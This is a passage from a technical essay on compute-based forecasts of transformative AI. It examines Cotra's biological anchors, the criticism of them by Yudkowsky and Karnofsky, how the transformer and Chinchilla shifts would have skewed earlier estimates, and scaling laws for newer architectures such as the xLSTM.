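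The experience column shows that little of the result is biological. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for 32 years performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP. The medium-horizon requirement is 30 billion times larger. Cotra allows a factor of ten for the architectures of 2020, and the remaining factor of three billion is the extra experience she expects a neural network to need.

Cotra bases all of these numbers on the algorithms of 2020 plus a few years of design work. For later years, she lowers the compute requirement at an assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

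### Lifetime, genome and evolution

Three other anchors use different biological quantities. They share the 2020 condition, but they make different assumptions about how the machine learns.

| Anchor | Median requirement | Weight | Assumption about the learning algorithm | What would survive a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ FLOP | 5% | It learns about as efficiently as a child, apart from a modest allowance for cruder methods. | The $10^{24}$ FLOP done by a brain in 32 years, but not the allowance |
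| Genome | $3\times10^{33}$ FLOP | 10% | It trains as few parameters as the genome has bytes, but follows the same data law as ordinary networks, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years. | The brain's FLOP/s and the size of the genome, but not the data law |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ FLOP | 10% | It searches about as efficiently as natural selection. | The whole figure, as a rough ceiling, if simulated selection would work |

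The lifetime anchor doesn't use a parameter count or a scaling law for data. Cotra multiplied the brain's lifetime total of $10^{24}$ FLOP by about a thousand, which gave a median of $10^{27}$ FLOP. She chose that multiplier partly because existing models needed much more experience than people. GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text and was still less useful than a person at almost any language-based job. She also argued that training resembles manufacturing, where Christiano had found human technology to be 1,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than nature.

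The lifetime anchor's estimate rose to $10^{28}$ when Cotra took account of what companies could already afford. The largest training run she considered, for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, had used about $10^{23}$ FLOP. She reasoned that if that much were enough for a transformative model, some company would have trained one. She therefore ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ and partly discounted those up to $10^{27}$, which removed about 30% of the anchor's distribution. The absence of such a model is good evidence about the methods companies had in 2020, but it is no evidence against a method needing less compute that nobody had invented. Cotra accepts this, allowing that requirements could fall below $10^{23}$ in later years. Her 5% weight on the lifetime anchor is also a judgement about 2020. She says the anchor could be right if, for example, researchers train a large model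 on far less data than existing trends imply, which would itself be a new paradigm.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes that coded for large brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so this anchor uses $7.5\times10^8$ parameters instead of $3\times10^{14}$. At $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second, each parameter would have to be used in about 13 million operations per second. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such an architecture, or that gradient descent would work on it.

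Cotra found it more plausible to use the genome as a measure of how much an ordinary network has to learn over long horizons. But mice have genomes about the same size as ours. If genome size determined how much training data was needed, a few million dollars would have been enough to train a model the size of a mouse brain to pick up new video games, but as of 2020 no model had learned to do this.

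For evolution, Cotra multiplied about $10^{16}$ seconds since the first neurons by $10^{25}$ FLOP/s for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment. She based the FLOP/s figure on tiny worms called nematodes, assuming $10^{21}$ animals at $10^4$ FLOP/s each. A new paradigm would not change this estimate. It might still be too low as a ceiling, because it leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment, and Cotra notes that simulating the DNA of early animals could take more compute than simulating their few neurons.

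The six anchors have 90% of the weight, and the other 10% is for the chance that 2020 methods would need even more compute than the evolution anchor implies. The three neural network anchors and the genome anchor all use the fitted data law, so 75 of the 90 percentage points on "biological" anchors depend on a regularity in how artificial networks learn. After adding forecasts of prices, spending and algorithmic progress, Cotra's model gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

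### Does the brain's figure apply to other designs?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the comparison with the brain entirely. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would conclude that general AI must arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOP seems more reasonable than comparing watts only because we know less about how each uses computation.

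He notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel. A fast serial machine can reproduce parallel work with the same number of operations, but a parallel machine can't always do the same for serial work. Some tasks that take a brain a huge number of operations may therefore take far fewer on a chip. He concludes that someone who thoroughly understood minds could build one as capable as a human's with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses.

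Yudkowsky also describes how an earlier estimate went wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at about $10^{13}$ operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. He left out the computation needed for training. In 1988, a programmer would typically write a chess program and run it, and almost nobody expected a separate training phase to use millions of times more computation. Deep learning then made training the main use of computation. Cotra's formula includes training, but a later paradigm could make her formula incomplete in the same way. This would be harder to correct than a wrong value of $K$, because forecasters would not know that a term was missing. Yudkowsky suggests that the first successful design might contain a large component that is not a neural network, in which case Cotra's parameters might not describe it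 at all.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky writes that he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but he still defends the method. He answers Yudkowsky by saying that Cotra never assumes transformative AI will come from deep learning. She reasons that by the time someone can afford to train one enormous model, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. He therefore reads her compute requirement as a soft upper bound.

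He also answered the comparison with watts. He would take a power-based forecast seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, had begun to match insects at about an insect's power consumption, and had begun to succeed at vision and speech recognition as its power consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought computation had roughly this record. This is a fair reason to prefer FLOP to watts, but the record is hard to check. Cotra says her framework implies that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she found "not obviously inconsistent" with what she saw. But there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee, so the framework would pass that test with a wide range of values for $F$.

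Yudkowsky's objection is convincing against $F$ as a best guess, because a single species, produced by a process unlike engineering, is weak evidence of what a different design will need. It is much weaker against Carlsmith's claim that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is probably enough with the right software. If machines can do the brain's work with fewer operations, as Yudkowsky believes, that claim is more likely to be true.

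Cotra's upper bound assumes that training can produce the right software. The brain shows that a program running on about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s can have human abilities, but not that gradient descent would find such a program among networks with $3\times10^{14}$ parameters, or how many examples that would take. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the data law and the horizon being roughly right, or at least not far too low, at a scale nobody had tried. If networks level off below human level, as Yudkowsky expected, there is no upper bound, even if Carlsmith is exactly right.

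Cotra gives about an 80% chance that the amount of compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and about a 90% chance for the evolution anchor. The middle of her distribution falls within the medium-horizon anchor, at roughly $3\times10^{34}$ FLOP. An upper bound that is likely to hold would be nearer to $10^{38}$ or $10^{41}$ FLOP, which is three and a half to six and a half orders of magnitude higher.

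Yudkowsky and Karnofsky are closer on evolution than their tone suggests, since both imply that the true requirement is lower than an earlier count of $10^{43}$ operations. Yudkowsky dismissed that count as absurdly high because people would find a way to design a mind with less computation than repeating the history of life. Karnofsky thought it reasonable to reject the number as a median, but he considered it relevant because people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

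Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors does not by itself show that Cotra's number is too high. In his dialogue, an imagined Open Philanthropy objects that he cannot call the estimate a predictable overestimate and also doubt that the method would work at all. He admits that there is "some justice" in this. He now says that the biological estimate would tell us very little about dates, and that he expects AI to arrive earlier because of his own model of AI progress.

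## Two past changes: the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe

Nobody can yet check a forecast of transformative AI against the outcome, but two past changes of paradigm would have made an earlier forecaster's estimates wrong. Transformers replaced LSTMs in language work after 2017. In 2022, developers kept the transformer but changed how they divided a compute budget between model size and data. For each change, one can use the older scaling law to estimate the compute needed for a later result, then compare that estimate with the compute actually used.

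### Training LSTMs and transformers side by side

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, using the same tokenizer. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight values at each of eleven widths, because a badly tuned LSTM would have made the transformer look better by comparison. They then took the lowest loss each architecture reached at each amount of compute from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest.

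| Network | Loss above 1.9 after $C$ FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM | $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$ |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | $74.9\,C^{-0.089}$ |
| Modern transformer | $86.2\,C^{-0.093}$ |

The 2017-style transformer lacks four later refinements: a newer activation function, a different kind and placement of normalisation, a better way of encoding word positions and a different learning-rate schedule. These refinements hardly changed the scaling exponent. They also helped less in combination than their separately measured gains suggested. At small scale, the step from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

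The gain from changing architecture grows as the target gets harder. To come within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to come within 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 for the budgets of 2017. They extrapolate it to 352 at $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which is where the trend among notable models stood in 2023. (The largest models of that year used far more.)

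Only the first two figures fall within the range of the experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP. The figure of 352 is therefore an extrapolation across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute.

### A forecast made in 2017

Suppose a forecaster in 2017 had known the LSTM law exactly and used it to estimate the compute needed to reach the loss of a typical notable model of 2023. On the fitted curves, a transformer needs $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP to reach that loss. The forecaster would have overestimated this by a factor of 352, predicting about $4.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

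Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the compute budgets of notable models. At that rate, budgets take about four years to grow 352-fold, so the forecaster would have expected the result about four years later than it came.

Most of this error was avoidable in 2017. If a forecaster had measured the transformer's gain over the LSTM at that year's compute budgets and divided the LSTM requirement by the result, 77, the estimate would have been too high by a factor of only 4.6, or about a year. If the forecaster had instead measured the gain in a very small trial and divided by 7.9, the estimate would still have been too high by a factor of 45.

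The error grows with the target. The figure of 352 is based on the assumption that developers split their compute budgets according to the 2020 rule, which wasted some compute. The next table uses the 2017-style transformer and the best split for both architectures.

| Compute the transformer needs | Requirement from the LSTM law | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ FLOP | $6\times10^{19}$ FLOP | 60 times |
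| $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP | $1.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP | 1,400 times |
| $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP (PaLM's budget) | $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP | 8,000 times |
| $10^{30}$ FLOP | $5\times10^{35}$ FLOP | 500,000 times |

The last row is the relevant one for transformative AI, but it is also the least reliable. Even so, an error of five or six orders of magnitude is smaller than the forecasters' own stated uncertainty. The middle 70% of the Direct Approach's distribution covers about 14 orders of magnitude when its two guesses are independent.

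The LSTM forecast would have held as an upper bound if LSTMs had kept improving along the same line. No one has tested this by training an LSTM with $10^{25}$ FLOP.

### How secure is the difference in slope?

The weakest part of the calculation is the gap between 0.067 and 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap by a quarter in each direction while holding the LSTM's measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of all algorithmic gains up to 2023 then ranged from a factor of 485 to 35,860, compared with 3,360 in the main analysis. If the other gains stay the same, the gain from replacing the LSTM ranges from about 50 to 3,800, compared with 352. A less careful test, which changes the slope without fixing the curve at any measured point, gives a total between 17 and 2.16 million.

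The comparison also depends on the baseline, which was a plain single-layer LSTM. They left out newer recurrent designs such as the xLSTM. Using one layer was not a handicap at this scale, since two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tried and had a shallower slope. They also switched off dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting, after finding that it raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning to scale transformers. They concede that a wider search over settings might find an LSTM that scales better.

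One of their settings probably favours the LSTM. All the models read sequences of only 128 tokens, and a transformer's advantage may be greater on long texts, where an LSTM has to carry everything in its running memory. Another setting may put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because its training signal reached back only 32 tokens, a limit they took from a well-known 2017 recipe.

Other research suggests that architecture hardly affects the exponent. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. According to *Neural Scaling Laws*, a set of notes on the subject, they found that a better architecture lowered the whole error curve but left its slope unchanged. The slope depended on the task, ranging from 0.07 for language models that predict words to 0.35 for image classification. If this also held for transformers and LSTMs,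 the transformer's gain would be constant and the 2017 forecast would be easy to correct.

Bansal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for machine translation in 2022. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) reuses their data and describes the five model designs behind it. Four were transformers of various shapes, and the fifth used a transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. This is weak evidence about LSTMs on their own, because the only design with an LSTM also used a transformer.

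Both studies also measured how error falls as the amount of data grows, but a forecaster needs to know how it falls as compute grows. An architecture could leave the data exponent $\beta$ at 0.28 and still change the compute exponent, $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, by changing the parameter exponent $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.34 to 0.18 would reduce the compute exponent by 29%, which is about the gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer.

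A theoretical result from 2026 fits this reading. According to the blog post *Scaling laws*, Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent, $\beta$, from two statistics of the text alone: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. If they are right, $\beta$ depends on the language and would stay the same under a new architecture, though $\alpha$ might still change.

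It is also hard to determine an exponent by fitting a curve. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the results almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 best predicted the results beyond a billion examples. The larger of these exponents is 1.7 times the smaller, whereas the transformer's exponent is only 1.4 times the LSTM's. Gundlach and colleagues report an error of at most 0.001 on each exponent, but that measures only how closely a power law fits their data points. Their comparison is somewhat safer than the image example because they used the same irreducible loss for every network, and changing it within a reasonable range made little difference.

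Transformers seem more likely than not to have a steeper slope. The gain rose from 7.9 to 29 within the range of the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern in speech models. It is much less certain that the slopes differ by the same amount over another five orders of magnitude.

### Seven times or sixty?

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives an independent estimate, which later work seems to have misquoted. It fits a scaling law with an extra term for transformers to published test results for 103 transformers and 127 other language models, mostly recurrent ones, rather than running training experiments of this kind. In this fit, the transformer lowered the reducible loss by 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that this small reduction is equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (95% confidence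 interval 3.3 to 45.7).

Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the change from LSTMs to transformers, and describe their own estimate of 77-fold as slightly larger. The 60 probably comes from a result that Ho and colleagues quote from Hernandez and Brown, who found in 2020 that a transformer from 2017 matched a translation model from 2014 with 61 times less compute. That comparison has a different task and starting point. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is about a tenth of 77, and even the top of their interval is below 77.

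Part of the disagreement comes from how they built their formula. It gives transformers and other networks the same exponents, so it cannot capture a difference in slope between them. The gain is nearly constant, at 6.6 for a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP and 7.2 for $10^{25}$. The formula also has a term for general progress over time, which applies each year's improvements to recurrent models too. Gundlach and colleagues instead compare against a plain LSTM that somebody could have built in 2012.

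Ho and colleagues also tried versions of the formula in which the exponents change over time. These predicted unseen results about as well as the version they chose, so we can't tell from their data whether the gain grows with scale. Sanderson and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for runs of around $10^{19}$ FLOP, which is between the other two estimates.

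If the gain were a constant 7.2, the 2017 forecast would have been too high by less than one order of magnitude, instead of two and a half. In both cases, the LSTM law overstated the compute requirement, and a forecaster in 2017 had no good way to know by how much.

### The same network with a different recipe

In the second change, nobody replaced the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for transformers in 2020, along with a rule for spending a larger budget. In the units used here, the rule is

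$$N = 3.6\times10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6\times10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With ten times more compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

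For a budget of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model of 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

Later studies, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise, traced the mistake to details of the small experiments behind the 2020 rule. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers. This table makes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving it out distorts the trend. They also gave every run a warm-up period of the same length, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, and this hurt the shortest runs most.

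The mistake did little harm at the sizes where they had tested the rule. It does steadily more harm at larger sizes, because the model grows so fast that its term in the excess loss soon hardly matters, while the data term barely shrinks. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, about 85% of the excess loss comes from the shortage of data.

At large enough compute, the data term makes up nearly all of the reducible loss, and under the 2020 rule it falls as $C^{-0.27\beta}$. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give an exponent of 0.076, about half the 0.154 achieved by the best split of compute between parameters and data. A mistake in the recipe therefore has much the same effect at large scale as an inferior architecture.

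Gundlach and colleagues treat the printed formula as true and calculate that the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. However, the printed constants are a poor basis for this calculation. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* points out, when discussing the corrected fit, that these constants are inconsistent with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the constants imply about 93 tokens per parameter. Repeating the calculation with the corrected constants gives smaller savings.

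| Compute spent under the 2020 rule | Saving, printed constants | Saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 18 times | 8 times |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 130 times | 39 times |

The optimal ratio is still an estimate. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* (2026) finds that one of the Chinchilla paper's methods gives biased answers and recommends fitting the whole loss formula directly.

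Developers wasted less compute than the table suggests, because they followed the 2020 rule only partway. For GPT-3's budget, the rule calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The best split between parameters and tokens would have reached the same loss with a third of the compute under the printed formula, or about 60% of it under the corrected one. For PaLM, it would have reduced compute by a factor of 3.6 under the printed formula and 1.7 under the corrected one. Ho and colleagues use a different method and get similar factors, from 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 to 4 for models the size of PaLM.

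### What the new recipe did to the top-down estimate

The Direct Approach came out a year after the Chinchilla paper and assumes the best division of the compute budget. In its worked example, reaching the required excess loss of 0.00445 takes $1.1\times10^{35}$ FLOP with the printed constants. Reaching the same loss under the 2020 rule would take about $3\times10^{48}$ FLOP. With the corrected constants, the two figures are $2.8\times10^{32}$ and about $10^{40}$.

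So a recipe error that made real developers use two to four times as much compute as they needed becomes an error of about eight to thirteen orders of magnitude when someone extends it to the scale of the forecast. No developer would have gone that far without noticing, since anyone can train a smaller model on more text and compare. But a forecaster cannot run that comparison at the scale of the forecast. The best division of compute between model size and training text known in 2023 may also have a flaw that is too small to notice at $10^{24}$ FLOP but would waste a lot of compute at $10^{35}$ FLOP.

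The Direct Approach could not have worked with the scaling law used in 2020. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that Kaplan and colleagues modelled loss as a power law in scale, with no irreducible part. The method needs an estimate of that part to calculate the excess loss, which it converts into a judge's verdict.

### What it did to the brain-based estimate

The Chinchilla rule for dividing a training budget is relevant to Cotra's estimate, even though that estimate starts from the brain, because she calculates the amount of training from a data law, $1{,}700\,P^{0.8}$. Under her law, data grow more slowly than parameters, whereas under the Chinchilla rule they grow in proportion.

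For her model of $3\times10^{14}$ parameters, 20 data points per parameter makes $6\times10^{15}$, instead of the $6.5\times10^{14}$ from her own law. In the short-horizon anchor, each data point lasts a median of 32 subjective seconds, and the model runs on $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second. The requirement becomes

$$10^{16} \times 32 \times 6\times10^{15} \approx 2\times10^{33}\ \text{FLOP}$$

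The same multiplication with her own data law gives $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP, so the new recipe raises the anchor about ninefold. The increase is nearly 200-fold relative to her published median of $10^{31}$ FLOP. If we can simply multiply medians, the published median corresponds to only about $3\times10^{13}$ data points, or one for every ten parameters, so her full probability model seems to centre on much less data than the formula does.

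If the exponent changes from 0.8 to 1, the constant of 1,700 has to change too. Otherwise the law would require 1,700 data points per parameter at every model size, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found about 20. Cotra's law and the 20-to-1 rule agree at about 4.4 billion parameters, well within the range of models that existed in 2020. Above that size, the 20-to-1 rule requires more data than Cotra's law, and the gap widens as the model grows. The brain-sized model is about 70,000 times larger than the size at which they agree.

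The calculation also treats one token as one data point, which is debatable. Hoffmann and colleagues counted tokens, and a model that predicts text gets a signal from each one. A data point in the short-horizon anchor is a much longer stretch of experience. If the brain-sized model only had to learn to predict text, training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take $1.1\times10^{31}$ FLOP by the usual $6ND$ formula, which happens to match Cotra's published median. It is unknown whether the 20-to-1 ratio also applies to signals that arrive every half a minute.

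The Chinchilla recipe made training more efficient, yet it raises the brain-based compute requirement while lowering the top-down one. The top-down method, the Direct Approach, fixes the loss and calculates the least compute needed to reach it, so more efficient training lowers the requirement. Cotra's brain-based method fixes the size of the model and then estimates how much data a model of that size should get, which the Chinchilla recipe increases.

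Suppose a developer trains a transformer with $3\times10^{14}$ parameters on $6.5\times10^{14}$ tokens, the amount Cotra's law gives for a model of that size. Training takes $1.2\times10^{30}$ FLOP, and the model's excess loss is 0.0124 under the corrected formula. The developer can use the Chinchilla result in two ways.

| What stays fixed | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
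| Original run | $3\times10^{14}$ | $6.5\times10^{14}$ | $1.2\times10^{30}$ FLOP | 0.0124 |
| The loss | $1.1\times10^{14}$ | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | $8.9\times10^{29}$ FLOP | 0.0124 |
| The size of the model | $3\times10^{14}$ | $6\times10^{15}$ | $1.1\times10^{31}$ FLOP | 0.0080 |

The compute requirement falls by a quarter if the loss is held fixed, but rises ninefold if the model's size is held fixed. In the second case, the extra compute also produces a better model. Cotra's method can't account for that improvement because it identifies the transformative model by size rather than performance.

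The higher figure is therefore hard to defend as an upper bound. If the original amount of training would have been enough for transformative AI, it still is. The argument for raising the anchor is that Cotra's data law may underestimate how much data a brain-sized network needs, and that the Chinchilla runs are better evidence on this than what she had in 2020. That is reasonable for a best guess, but the runs show how to get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget, not how much data a network needs before it can do what a brain does.

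The medium- and long-horizon anchors use the same model size and data law, so they also rise ninefold. The genome anchor falls by about 30%, because it has only $7.5\times10^8$ parameters, and at that size Cotra's law gives more than 20 data points per parameter. The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the data law, so they do not change.

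## Current alternatives to the standard transformer

Several designs now compete with the standard transformer, as it once competed with the LSTM. Their effect on a compute estimate again depends on whether they change the scaling exponent or only multiply efficiency by a constant.

### How the designs work

A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models and modern recurrent networks instead update a fixed-size memory at every token, so their computation grows only in proportion to length. The xLSTM, a recent successor to the LSTM, can process a whole sequence in parallel during training, which the LSTM cannot. Linear attention, a close relative of these models, rearranges the attention formula so that a running summary of the text replaces the comparisons with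 individual tokens.

Sparse attention compares fewer pairs of tokens than standard attention does. According to *The Post-Transformer Era*, from the newsletter genfutures, the Chinese model DeepSeek 3.2 learns which earlier tokens to ignore.

A memory of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so some developers build hybrids, which mix recurrent or linear layers with ordinary attention. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, note that in theory the recurrent layers also help with state tracking (following how a situation changes), a weakness of pure transformers.

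Mixture-of-experts models can keep attention unchanged and split much of the rest of the network into many "experts", with each token passing through only a few.

Diffusion language models change the training objective, though the network is often still a transformer. The model learns to restore hidden tokens in a text, and it writes by filling in a blank passage over several steps. Its training loss is usually only an upper limit on the loss that the Direct Approach needs, so a forecaster who put it into the formula would overestimate how easily a judge could recognise the text as machine-written.

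### Ten architectures in 2022

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and fitted a line to each architecture's performance against its compute. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.49 for a close variant with a different kind of internal layer, 0.32 for a network based on convolutions, and 0.25 for the Performer, an early form of linear attention. Several designs matched or beat the transformer at small scale but fell behind at larger scale.

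These slopes differ from the scaling exponents discussed so far because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones did not get more text. Each line is also based on only a handful of model sizes. Switch, the mixture-of-experts design, had a slope of only 0.23, but Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled up its largest version badly. The second-largest Switch model reached a lower loss than the corresponding transformer while using a third less computation per pass.

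Three of their models reached the same loss, 1.61, on the training text but performed differently after further training on language-understanding tasks. On the GLUE tests, the standard transformer scored 86.4, a transformer that shortens its input as it goes scored 79.8, and the MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing information between positions, scored 57.3. The Direct Approach's step from loss to competence therefore seems to depend on architecture, at least in models this small, and correcting the exponent would not fix this.

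### The xLSTM against the transformer

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, ran a much larger comparison of just two designs. They trained 292 transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2 and 380 xLSTMs, using the same data and training recipe. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and training compute ranged from $2.8\times10^{18}$ to $8.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss throughout that range. Some of the team work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM, so an independent replication would be useful.

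For a given compute budget, the best xLSTM has more parameters than the best transformer but trains on about as many tokens. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size for the best model at each budget, both designs fell close to one line. They attribute the xLSTM's larger size to its memory updates, which take less compute than attention and so leave more for the rest of the network. If so, the xLSTM's advantage comes mostly from needing less compute per token at a given size, rather than from learning more from the same text.

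The fitted exponents for transformers and xLSTMs hardly differ. Beck and colleagues compared the two at five ratios of training tokens to parameters, from 22 to 550, and found exponents of 0.047 to 0.050 for transformers and 0.046 or 0.047 for xLSTMs. The transformer's exponent was 2% to 6% larger at every ratio. If these fits held at larger scales, the largest gap would eliminate a twofold xLSTM advantage after about five more orders of magnitude of compute, and the smallest after about fourteen.

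I would not take the gap between these exponents literally, because a constant gain could produce it. Beck and colleagues fitted the exponents to the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part, which is why they are much smaller than the 0.15 of earlier sections. The slope of the whole loss is the true exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that training can still remove. Suppose a transformer has a true exponent of 0.178 and a loss of 2.22, of which 1.82 is irreducible. A design with the same true exponent and a constant twofold gain would have a loss of about 2.17. A smaller share of that loss is removable, so the design's slope would look about 10% shallower. A gain well below twofold would explain a gap of 2% to 6%.

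Attention could also contribute to the gap. It takes up a smaller share of a transformer's compute as the network gets wider, so the gap should narrow slightly as transformers grow if text length stays fixed. But Beck and colleagues found that the xLSTM's advantage increased with longer texts.

### Are the exponents fixed?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that most changes of architecture should affect only the constants. Theirs is a position paper that builds on three earlier studies they co-wrote. They split the loss into four parts:

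$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

Here $L_0$ is the irreducible loss, $D$ the number of training tokens, $m$ the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) and $\ell$ its number of layers. The coefficients $c_D$, $c_m$ and $c_\ell$ depend on the data and the design, but the exponents do not.

The data term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities for the next token. When one token is nearly certain, the signal for improving the scores becomes very weak, and progress slows to a power law in training time with an exponent of one third. Each training step normally uses new text, so the same power law applies to the number of training tokens.

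The width term arises because a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, and the resulting interference is inversely proportional to width. The depth term arises because successive layers make similar small corrections, and averaging over more of them reduces the error.

The number of parameters grows roughly as $m^2\ell$, so in a model of the best shape, width and depth both grow as the cube root of its size. This gives a size exponent of one third. Splitting compute optimally between size and data halves this exponent to one sixth, or 0.167, which is between the 0.154 implied by the printed Chinchilla constants and the 0.178 implied by the corrected ones. Liu and Gore find that the formula also fits two other families of transformers. When they let the exponent on training time vary, it is between 0.31 and 0.37 in four models.

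Their tests cover only dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. For mixture-of-experts models, they predict that the coefficients will change but the exponents will not, provided the same mechanisms are at work. The xLSTM result gives their explanation some support, since an xLSTM also has a Softmax output and many similar layers. The single-layer LSTMs in the previous section are a poor test of it because they have no stack of layers to average over.

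Some other evidence is less favourable. Theories that derive the data exponent from the statistics of text, such as Cagnetta and colleagues', put it at 0.14 to 0.19, about half of one third. Liu and Gore suggest that these theories describe early training, before the model's predictions become sharply peaked. The slopes that Tay and colleagues report differ far more than fixed exponents seem to allow, although different coefficients alone could produce different slopes when the amount of text is held constant.

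In the xLSTM study, Beck and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. It described their runs better than the Chinchilla form. For the xLSTM, its constants imply a compute exponent of about 0.084, half of what Liu and Gore predict, and an irreducible loss of only about 1.1. Over a limited range, a lower irreducible loss with a smaller exponent gives nearly the same curve, so the runs cannot show which is right. However, halving the excess loss takes 64 times more compute if the exponent is one sixth and about 4,000 times more if it is 0.084. The choice of formula therefore affects a forecast much more here than the choice between a transformer and an xLSTM.

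If Liu and Gore are right, the worked example of the Direct Approach depends less on whether it uses the printed or the corrected constants. With Chinchilla's excess loss as the starting point and an exponent of one sixth, the requirement is $1.5\times10^{34}$ FLOP with the printed constants and $1.1\times10^{33}$ with the corrected ones. These estimates differ by a factor of 13, compared with about 400 for the original pair. The irreducible loss remains uncertain.

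They also believe that the number of steps limits training more than the supply of new text does, so a developer might keep reducing the loss by reusing data once the collection is large and varied enough. That would ease the shortage of text described earlier. Their fits do not test this belief, because the fits rely on training in which nearly every step uses new tokens.

Designs that keep the softmax output and a deep stack of layers seem more likely to improve compute efficiency by a constant factor than to change the scaling exponent. The xLSTM runs support this up to about $10^{23}$ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude below the estimated requirement for transformative AI. Beck and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts models and xLSTM hybrids to future work.

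### What leading models use, and a bet about it

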